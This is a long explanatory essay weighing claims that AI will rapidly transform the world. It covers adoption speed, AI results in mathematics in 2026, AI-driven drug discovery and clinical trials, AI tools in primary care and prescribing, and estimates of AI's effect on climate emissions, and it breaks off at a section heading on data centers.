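Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most sustained case that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the wider changes that follow, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals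 make simple apps for themselves, and full adaptation might mean extremely personalized software.

The history of steam power offers some support for this. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. To get the full benefits, people also had to reorganize their work by moving into factories, much as companies later had to redesign their production lines for electricity.

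In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reported that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks in place. In the formula, *s* is large and *f* is small. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that in law and scientific research, rivals may use productivity gains mainly to compete harder with one another, with little benefit to anyone else.

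They also warn against mistaking access for use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. But this example also weakens their argument, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT switch between models automatically. A product change can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption very quickly, though it is harder to imagine a similar fix for air traffic control.

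Even if adoption is slow, AI could bring large benefits, though far smaller than those of a compressed century. In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen estimated that, because of human bottlenecks, AI would raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. An economy growing at the higher rate would double in 28 years instead of 35. Amodei mentions in a footnote that even an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would transform the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programs for older people.

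Other observers who work with AI every day disagree just as widely. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and argued that society now resists change more than in earlier technological revolutions. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 458* (2026), expected a class of technology that has never existed before, possibly within two years, and with it more change than anybody alive has experienced. He argued that if progress continues as he expects, nobody can treat AI as a normal technology.

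Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of disagreement to people's beliefs about how technology changes over time more than to technical facts about AI. They argue that anyone who thinks AGI will inevitably transform society needs a strong case. As an early example of extrapolation going wrong, they cite the American historian Henry Adams, who predicted from the growth of coal mining that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Amodei similarly extrapolates from a trend when he suggests that the human lifespan, which almost doubled in the twentieth century, could double again to 150. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and that slowing aging would take quite different methods.

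In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor qualified the position in their original essay, admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct unless and until such a discontinuity occurred. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the prediction of a compressed century as technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing every bottleneck.

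That label is unfair to Amodei's essay, which lists laws, habits and the behavior of governments among the things that limit intelligence. The two sides have also moved closer together than it suggests. Kapoor and his colleagues now criticize people who name a bottleneck without asking whether it can be removed. If somebody objects that clinical trials will delay new drugs, they want to ask whether reform could make testing faster, as Amodei does. The two sides still disagree mostly about how quickly intelligence can get around human constraints, and new AI capabilities provide little evidence about that. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that evidence of very fast adoption should change people's opinion of their thesis, but that a disappointing model or a sudden breakthrough should not.

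### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

Pure mathematics is a useful place to test whether AI can supply new knowledge, because other obstacles hardly matter there. An open problem is, by definition, one that nobody yet knows how to solve. Researchers don't need to grow cells, build a reactor or get government approval to solve it, and a computer program can check a proof once somebody has written it in a suitable formal language.

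AI progress was extremely fast. According to Fortune (2026), AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in mid-2025. A year later an Anthropic employee announced that AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of 372 papers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days the following month in which a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis appeared, along with a stream of smaller results, some from a 16-year-old student who ran her own AI system on a laptop.

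The same ten days included two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. A polynomial number of operations grows like e^(*k* log *n*) for some fixed number *k*. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the number of operations grows at least as fast as e raised to a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually overtakes every polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker exponent of 5/4.

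These results are strong evidence that AI can produce important new knowledge cheaply. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have seen AI solutions to the most famous open problems as a reason to panic. He criticizes people who respond to each success by choosing a harder test. There is no longer any doubt that AI can make original discoveries on problems whose solution is a formal proof.

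The results also show that even when AI speeds up discovery, progress can be limited by how quickly people can check the work. Others could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating one determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same place, and they had done so by the next morning. In August 2026 the same Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning roughly that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. The accompanying paper, written using Claude, was nearly 100 pages long. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was so badly written that it would "take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed.

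Outside mathematics, checking is harder still. VentureBeat's list for November also includes a "candidate framework" for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer can check whether such a theory is consistent, but only observation can show whether it describes nature correctly. Amodei's example of particle physics has the same problem, because physicists already have more theories than data. Open-ended research is also hard to check, because nobody can specify in advance what a good result would look like. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first trials of such work, and they see a growing gap between these tasks and ones with easily verified answers.

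A correct result may also take a long time to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers. One contains an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but he certainly doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He also thinks it foolish to dismiss the results for that reason, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find all sorts of applications, some of them practical. Mathematicians would have to understand the ideas first, though, unless people are content to leave that work to AI too.

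In the bottleneck formula, *f* is close to 1 when a machine both finds a proof and checks it. It is much smaller for a cure or a new power source, and nobody can infer how much smaller from the speed of the mathematics. The results of 2026 should therefore make people much more confident that AI can supply knowledge. They should raise confidence in testing only where tests are cheap to run, and they do little to settle the dispute over adoption.

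### Five questions for a concrete account

To turn the general argument into an account of a particular benefit, somebody has to fill in its steps. Five questions cover what is usually missing:

1. Which obstacle does AI remove? "Disease" is too broad an answer, and so is "a lack of intelligence". The obstacle might be that nobody knows what causes an illness, or that a country has too few nurses.
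2. What output of AI removes it? This could be a molecule, a design or a service. A higher score on a reasoning test is not enough.
3. Who has to act on the output? The answer should name the regulators, companies or households whose cooperation the benefit needs, and give them a reason to cooperate.
4. How long do the physical and social steps take? If they take up most of the time, a better model will shorten the whole process only slightly, unless somebody can run the steps in parallel or remove one.
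5. What would show failure? There should be a measure and a date at which a reasonable supporter would admit that the benefit had not arrived.

Altman answers only the second question, and only loosely, when he suggests that 10 gigawatts of computing power might reveal how to cure cancer. He names a cure as the output, but doesn't say what has prevented one so far, who would test and deliver it, how long they would need, or by what date to judge the attempt.

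Amodei's malaria example is stronger. The obstacle is that people need repeated treatment, and the output is a vaccine they need only once, which human researchers were already developing when he wrote. He calls on AI developers, policymakers and philanthropists to help, but doesn't say who should do what. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. His suggested goal is for the developing world to be healthier by then than rich countries were in 2024, which could be checked against health statistics. The weak point is the starting date, because if the goal were missed, a supporter could always argue that powerful AI had arrived late.

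## Can AI cure diseases and improve health care?

A promise to cure disease is easier to examine than most promises about AGI because medicine has an established route from idea to treatment, with records of how long each stage takes and how often it fails. Hassabis expects AI to design drugs much faster, and he gives a rough date of 2035. But he doesn't say which obstacle AI would remove, and the obstacle differs from one disease to the next. Scientists can trace cystic fibrosis or sickle cell anemia to a single faulty molecule. "Cancer", however, covers more than 200 diseases, according to an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. A tumor may also send chemical signals through the blood that prepare other organs for its cells before any of them spread.

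A new drug also needs patients to try it, companies to pay for the trials and regulators to approve it. Amodei has come closest to saying what would count as failure, with his figure of a 95 percent reduction in cancer. The best data are on how long the physical steps take.

### From target to approval

Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein that scientists believe helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then improve the molecule and test it in cells and animals. If it still looks promising, the company tests it on people in three phases and then applies for approval to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

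*AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's clinical record, puts the conventional time from target to first human trial at three to six years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reproduces the FDA's figures for the three phases of clinical trials.

| Step | Purpose | Typical time | Share that moves on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a target and a molecule worth trying | 3 to 6 years | Varies widely | Much faster, by up to half at some large companies |
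| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Molecules seem to pass more often |
| Phase 2 | Look for a benefit in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear improvement |
| Phase 3 | Confirm benefit and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Some help with recruiting and monitoring |
| FDA review | Decide whether to approve | About 6 months with priority | Most applications | Some help with paperwork |

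Multiplying the three pass rates gives an overall success rate of 6 to 7 percent. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), gives a higher average for phase 3, about 58 percent, which would raise the overall rate to 13 percent. Teslo also cites an overall rate of about 10 percent. The rate is lower for cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less than 5 percent chance of passing all three phases, which take an average of 10.8 years and cost an average of $671 million, counting the cost of failures.

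FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by October 9, a pace of about 60 a year. At a success rate of 10 percent, 60 approvals require about 600 candidates to enter trials. If AI raised the rate to 20 percent, the same 600 candidates would yield 120 approvals, and at 50 percent they would yield 300. Patients would eventually have far more treatments, and companies would waste much less money on failures.

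Even if AI sped up the early work on a drug, patients would still wait years for it. Amodei says drugs usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Adding 4.5 years for the earlier work gives about 12 years from target to approval. Halving the earlier work would cut the total to just under 10 years, and doing it instantly would still leave about 7.5. A drug that entered trials in early 2027 would therefore reach patients in 2034 or 2035, however quickly AI had designed it. For Hassabis's date to hold, the drugs that end disease would have to be in trials already or about to enter them, unless trials become much shorter. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026) is enthusiastic about AI in the industry but "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years.

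AI has clearly sped up early drug development. In *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, senior scientists at companies including GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly say AI has cut the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half. These are the companies' own estimates, but they are consistent with figures from Insilico Medicine, which builds its drug programs around AI. It says it takes 13 months on average to choose a candidate molecule, compared with an industry norm of two and a half to four years. The evidence that AI speeds up clinical trials is more tentative. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which found that AI tools could save months in recruiting patients, monitoring them and interpreting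 the data.

### Why AlphaFold worked so well

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best evidence that AI can remove an obstacle in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which determines what the protein can attach to. A doctoral student could spend years finding the shapes of a handful of proteins by experiment. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for the proteins in the human body. The work earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

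Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well. Generations of biologists had added the structures they measured to the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind had a huge set of clean, standardized training examples. DeepMind also knew exactly what the system should produce, and laboratories could check the predictions with existing methods. Curing cancer is a much less well-defined problem. The treatment might be a pill, a vaccine or a dose of living cells, and doctors can find out whether it works only by treating patients.

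AlphaFold also solved a problem about molecules, which is far from curing most diseases. Knowing a protein's shape makes it easier for chemists to design a drug that fits it, but they still don't know whether blocking that protein will help anyone who is ill. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), a website whose count is zero, reports that Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, had not yet given any of its molecules to a person by November 25, 2026.

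### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further than any other drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. The disease scars the lungs, is eventually fatal, and affects more than three million people worldwide. Two approved drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but don't reverse it. One of Insilico's programs searched biological data and publications for a target and ranked a protein called TNIK first. Another designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that getting from the target to a candidate molecule took roughly 18 months.

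Insilico then ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95 percent confidence interval for the change, 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

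The gap between the two groups is about 119 mL. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published intervals, is roughly −10 to 250 mL, so chance could still explain the result. The measurements were also noisy. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, several times the effect the trial was meant to detect. Insilico repeated the analysis without those two patients.

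Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the trial, told Saintsing (*Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, 2025) that he was cautiously optimistic about TNIK. But he noted that Insilico had mined the same biological pathways and used the same laboratory models as everyone else in the field, an approach that "has failed to produce a new therapeutic in 14 years". He was also troubled that rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking one of the approved drugs. Insilico, however, reports a similar trend whether or not patients took them. The trial was small, and only about half the patients took either drug, so the data can't settle the question. The answer matters commercially because a new drug that doesn't improve on existing treatment would have to replace drugs that are about to become cheaper.

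A larger trial should settle most of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose in the phase 3 trial. The trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year.

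Insilico took about 18 months to find the molecule, but testing it has taken longer. More than three years passed between the first enrollment in phase 2a, in June 2023, and the first dose in phase 3, and the final result is still at least a year away.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Success rates across many companies are more informative about a method than one promising drug. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of the drug programs at more than 100 AI-focused companies, which found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of these, 21 of the 24 with phase 1 results had succeeded in that phase, as had 4 of the 10 with phase 2 results in theirs.

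*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with these properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on how well scientists understand the disease.

The samples are very small, though. With 4 successes out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for phase 2 is about 17 to 69 percent, so the true success rate could be half the historical norm or well above it. For phase 1, the interval is about 69 to 96 percent, and its lower end matches the FDA's usual figure. The phase 1 results may also be good simply because most AI programs have chosen familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely, an argument by Bender and colleagues reported in *Big Data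 and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70 to 87.5 percent and changed nothing else, approvals would rise by a quarter, from about 60 a year to 75. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double approvals. The largest gains therefore depend on phase 2, where AI has not yet shown an advantage.

Several early candidates have disappointed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a program that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did little. BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug failed. Most drugs fail, so these failures are not evidence against AI in particular, but they do show that a molecule designed by AI faces the same odds as others once it reaches patients.

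The pipeline is now larger. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 "AI-enabled" candidates that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1. But as of late November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved an AI-discovered drug.

That may appear to change in March 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14 percent on an approved rival. It is clearly a good drug, but whether AI discovered it is debatable. IntuitionLabs traces it to work that began around 2016, when Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger used physics-based simulations to design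 a molecule for a target that others had already validated. Nimbus also used machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as discovered by AI. Approval would be strong evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but it would be little evidence that AI can find new causes of disease. Nor would it show that AI makes drug development faster, since the decision would come about eleven years after the work began.

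### A new enzyme system

Amodei's case for a compressed century includes drugs but also relies heavily on new research tools such as CRISPR. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had used Claude to make a discovery that might lead to such a tool. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR.

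Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

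If Anthropic is right, its agents took less than a day to find something a specialist team had found first, which would still be impressive. If people steered the agents toward the answer, the episode is weaker evidence that AI can replace the few researchers who make such discoveries. Either way, as of early October nobody knew what the system does. Scientists needed 25 years to find the main use for CRISPR. AI may also shorten the time from discovery to use, but finding the enzymes doesn't show that it will.

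### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Since trials take up most of the time, developers have turned to the rules that govern them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei predicts that regulators will receive many more drugs because of AI, and that these drugs will be safer and more effective. He argues that the present system is built on the assumption that most candidates will fail, and that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" it. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI toxicity predictions in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some placebo patients. He also wants faster approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue".

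Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and writes about drug development, had already challenged Amodei's reasoning after an earlier interview in which he speculated that better drugs might cut trials to a year. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome, however good the drug is.

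Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Scientists have an unusually reliable animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 trials succeed. If better predictions were enough, many companies should be developing osteoporosis drugs, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

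Amodei has an answer to part of this, because a much stronger drug needs a smaller trial. In a trial that compares two equal groups and counts events such as fractures, the usual estimate is

events needed ≈ 31 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the rate of fractures on the new drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. The formula gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level of significance. A drug that cuts fractures by 30 percent (*h* = 0.7) needs about 250 fractures across the two groups. One that cuts them by 70 percent (*h* = 0.3) needs only about 22. With the same number of patients, such a trial would reach its total roughly nine times sooner, so four years could become less than six months. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press, which published her essay, made a similar point without the arithmetic. If every patient with a chronic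 disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need a 15-year study to see that it worked.

Teslo's argument is therefore too sweeping if AI produces drugs of that strength, but no results so far suggest that it has. Her argument is also more convincing for harms and lasting benefits. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes two years to appear, researchers have to follow those people for two years. Similarly, finding out whether cancer patients are still in remission after five years requires following them for five years.

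The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will use faster discovery to press for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trials at all. Patients would then bear risks that a trial would have revealed. This worry is reasonable for Amodei's fast track, since regulators can't tell in advance which drugs will justify his optimism. It applies less to his proposal to set standards for new methods before anyone relies on them.

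Both Amodei and Teslo want more use of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as bone density that reliably predict how patients will fare, so a trial can finish without waiting for fractures or deaths. Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which the FDA based about 92 percent of blood cancer approvals on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumors. But persuading regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process more than a lack of scientific ability.

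Amodei and Teslo differ most over early trials. Amodei wants regulators to demand less of these trials, while Teslo wants many more of them, and sooner. She points to Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

### The missing data

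Teslo wants more early trials partly because better AI models require better human data. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. Researchers get human data by running trials, which proceed at today's pace.

Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that science will depend on "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations" as well as on cleverness. In his field, the most useful observation may be how long a primate lives, and no company can quickly measure thousands of primate lifespans. Robots can do some repetitive laboratory work, but Kimmel says they struggle with tasks that need constant small adjustments by hand.

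AI can't find all the answers in old records, because researchers never recorded some important variables and no model can recover them. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says the industry has "piles and piles of data" but doubts that anyone can clean and categorize it. A more capable AI might need fewer new measurements, or choose better ones, which would be a real gain, but it would still need some.

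People in the field disagree about how badly a lack of data affects AI research on cancer. Transformer says cancer has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Fidji Simo, a former OpenAI executive, is more hopeful. According to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she believes decades of investment have produced large cancer datasets covering genes, images and patients' outcomes, while many complex chronic diseases have nothing comparable. She considers the lack of suitable data a bigger obstacle than regulation in many areas. Simo co-founded a company that collects such data, so she has an interest in saying this. If she is right, AI should make faster progress against cancer than against chronic illnesses that doctors have measured poorly.

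### Better care with existing medicine

Health care could improve a great deal without new cures, because patients often get the wrong diagnosis or can't see a doctor at all. AI products can help with these problems without a drug trial, and the evidence for this is more direct than the evidence that AI can cure diseases.

In the most informative study, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult. This tool checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician remains in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. In a sample of records reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment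 errors.

Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda. If that is 16 percent of all visits with such errors, around 115,000 visits a year would still involve one. The benefit also depended on managers fitting the tool into clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. The study did not find a significant difference in whether patients later felt better. Fewer errors should lead to better health, but showing this would take a much larger or longer study. OpenAI took part in the research, which is another reason for an independent group to repeat it.

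Utah has gone further by letting AI prescribe. One company's system can already renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state can learn from errors while they are few and mild, but success with acne creams would not show that an AI can safely prescribe for heart disease.

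These projects are relevant to developers' promises about access, such as Zuckerberg's health agent for everyone. Penda's results support the narrower claim that AI can improve care for people who have already reached a clinic. Utah's pilots may show whether AI can also serve people who would otherwise wait for an appointment or go without care. Amodei's hopes for the poorest countries, which none of these projects test, also depend on supplies, staff and money.

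Promises about cost are less well supported. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts the average cost of taking a drug through trials at more than $1 billion. A higher success rate would spread the cost of failures over more approved drugs, but a company that spends less on research doesn't have to charge patients less. Nintedanib and pirfenidone, the two older drugs for lung fibrosis, are about to become cheaper because their patents are expiring.

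## Can AI fix the climate?

A ten-year delay in finding a way to end carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions would add ten more years of the gas to the atmosphere, where much of it would stay for centuries, so the damage accumulates. Delay does harm in medicine too, but a late cure still works for people who fall ill after it arrives. Developers have nevertheless been vague about when AI will help the climate. In 2024, Altman listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs without giving a date, and Hassabis relies mainly on fusion power, which no company sells yet.

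People who say that AI will help the climate may be making any of three different claims. Some mean that narrow machine learning, software that does a single task such as forecasting wind, already cuts some emissions. Others mean that emissions would fall much further if most companies and households used such tools. Altman means that far more capable AI will solve the problem altogether. Energy savings from software in an office building are not evidence that AGI will invent a cheap fusion reactor, so each claim needs its own answers to the five questions.

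| Question | Narrow tools already cut emissions | Wide use could cut far more | AGI will solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which obstacle does AI remove? | Waste that people can't easily see or control | The same waste, plus the cost and poor appeal of some clean products | Unstated, or the difficulty of fusion |
| What does it produce? | Leak alerts, heating controls, better routes | The same tools, better grid forecasts, new proteins and batteries | An unknown technology, or a reactor design |
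| Who has to act? | Building managers, drivers, plant operators | Energy companies, regulators and consumers worldwide | Unstated |
| How long do the other steps take? | Little time where equipment is already digital | About ten years in the main estimates | Unstated |
| What would show failure? | Metered energy use doesn't fall | Savings in 2035 fall well short of the estimates | No measure or date |

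### Tools already in use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, published a report called *Energy and AI* in April 2025. *AI and climate change*, the IEA's summary of part of that report, gives examples of what AI can already do. Better control of heating and air conditioning can cut a building's energy use by around 10 percent. Better routes and driving make vehicles 5 to 10 percent more efficient, and a better fuel mix can improve a cement plant's energy efficiency by more than 2 percent. AI also helps oil and gas companies find methane leaks in satellite data and repair them sooner.

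These claims are modest and easy to test, because a building manager can compare energy bills before and after installing the software. AI's contribution to a larger change is harder to measure. Google's 2025 environmental report described a tool that uses computer vision to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce. Google said the tool had supported US installations that would help avoid about 6 million tonnes of emissions, around 6,000 times the emissions from the tool's own computing. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) checked the footnotes and found that the 6 million tonnes were the whole benefit of the solar panels. To work out AI's share, Google would need to know how many customers would have bought panels anyway.

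### How much could wider use save?

In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. According to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), that is about 5 percent of that year's energy-related emissions. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs AI might bring. The cut would be three to four times the emissions the IEA expected from all data centers in 2035, depending on how fast data centers grow.

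The 1.4 billion tonnes is an estimate of what could happen under favorable conditions, not a forecast. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure such wide adoption, and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Companies may lack data, digital equipment or skilled staff. Savings can also cause rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. If people switched from trains to self-driving cars, for example, more efficient driving might not reduce emissions.

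*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger figure of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. This figure covers three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions. CO2 equivalent converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | What AI is supposed to change | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
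|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Solar and wind installations deliver up to 20 percent more electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Alternative proteins win 18 to 50 percent of the market instead of 8 to 14 percent | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light road vehicles | 3.2 | More people share vehicles, and electric ones become cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5 to 0.6 |

In the baseline scenario, governments keep the climate pledges they have announced. Stern and colleagues assumed that a new product spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each product was, judged how AI would improve those ratings by 2035, and read the new market share off the curve.

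The estimates therefore depend heavily on Stern and colleagues' judgment of what AI can do for each product. In the highest estimate, meat and dairy account for 3.0 of the 5.4 billion tonnes, which requires AI to help make alternative proteins that taste better than meat and dairy and cost no more. The power estimate is also demanding, because most of the extra electricity has to come from using power that grids would otherwise waste. AI can't increase the wind, and Stern and colleagues expected it to have minimal effect on how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, because both are already cheap and attractive.

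They did not model rebound effects. Their data are not public, though Systemiq, the consultancy where most of them work, may share them on request. In *Green and intelligent*, a guest article for Google's sustainability website, Stern (2024) had also argued that AI could help keep warming within 1.5°C. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but outsiders can't fully check it.

The two estimates also differ in scope, because the IEA counted existing applications in the energy system, while Stern and colleagues included food and products that AI has yet to improve. The IEA's figure is the safer guide to what today's tools could do, but the agency called the potential cuts "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

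### Data centers are growing faster than the savings

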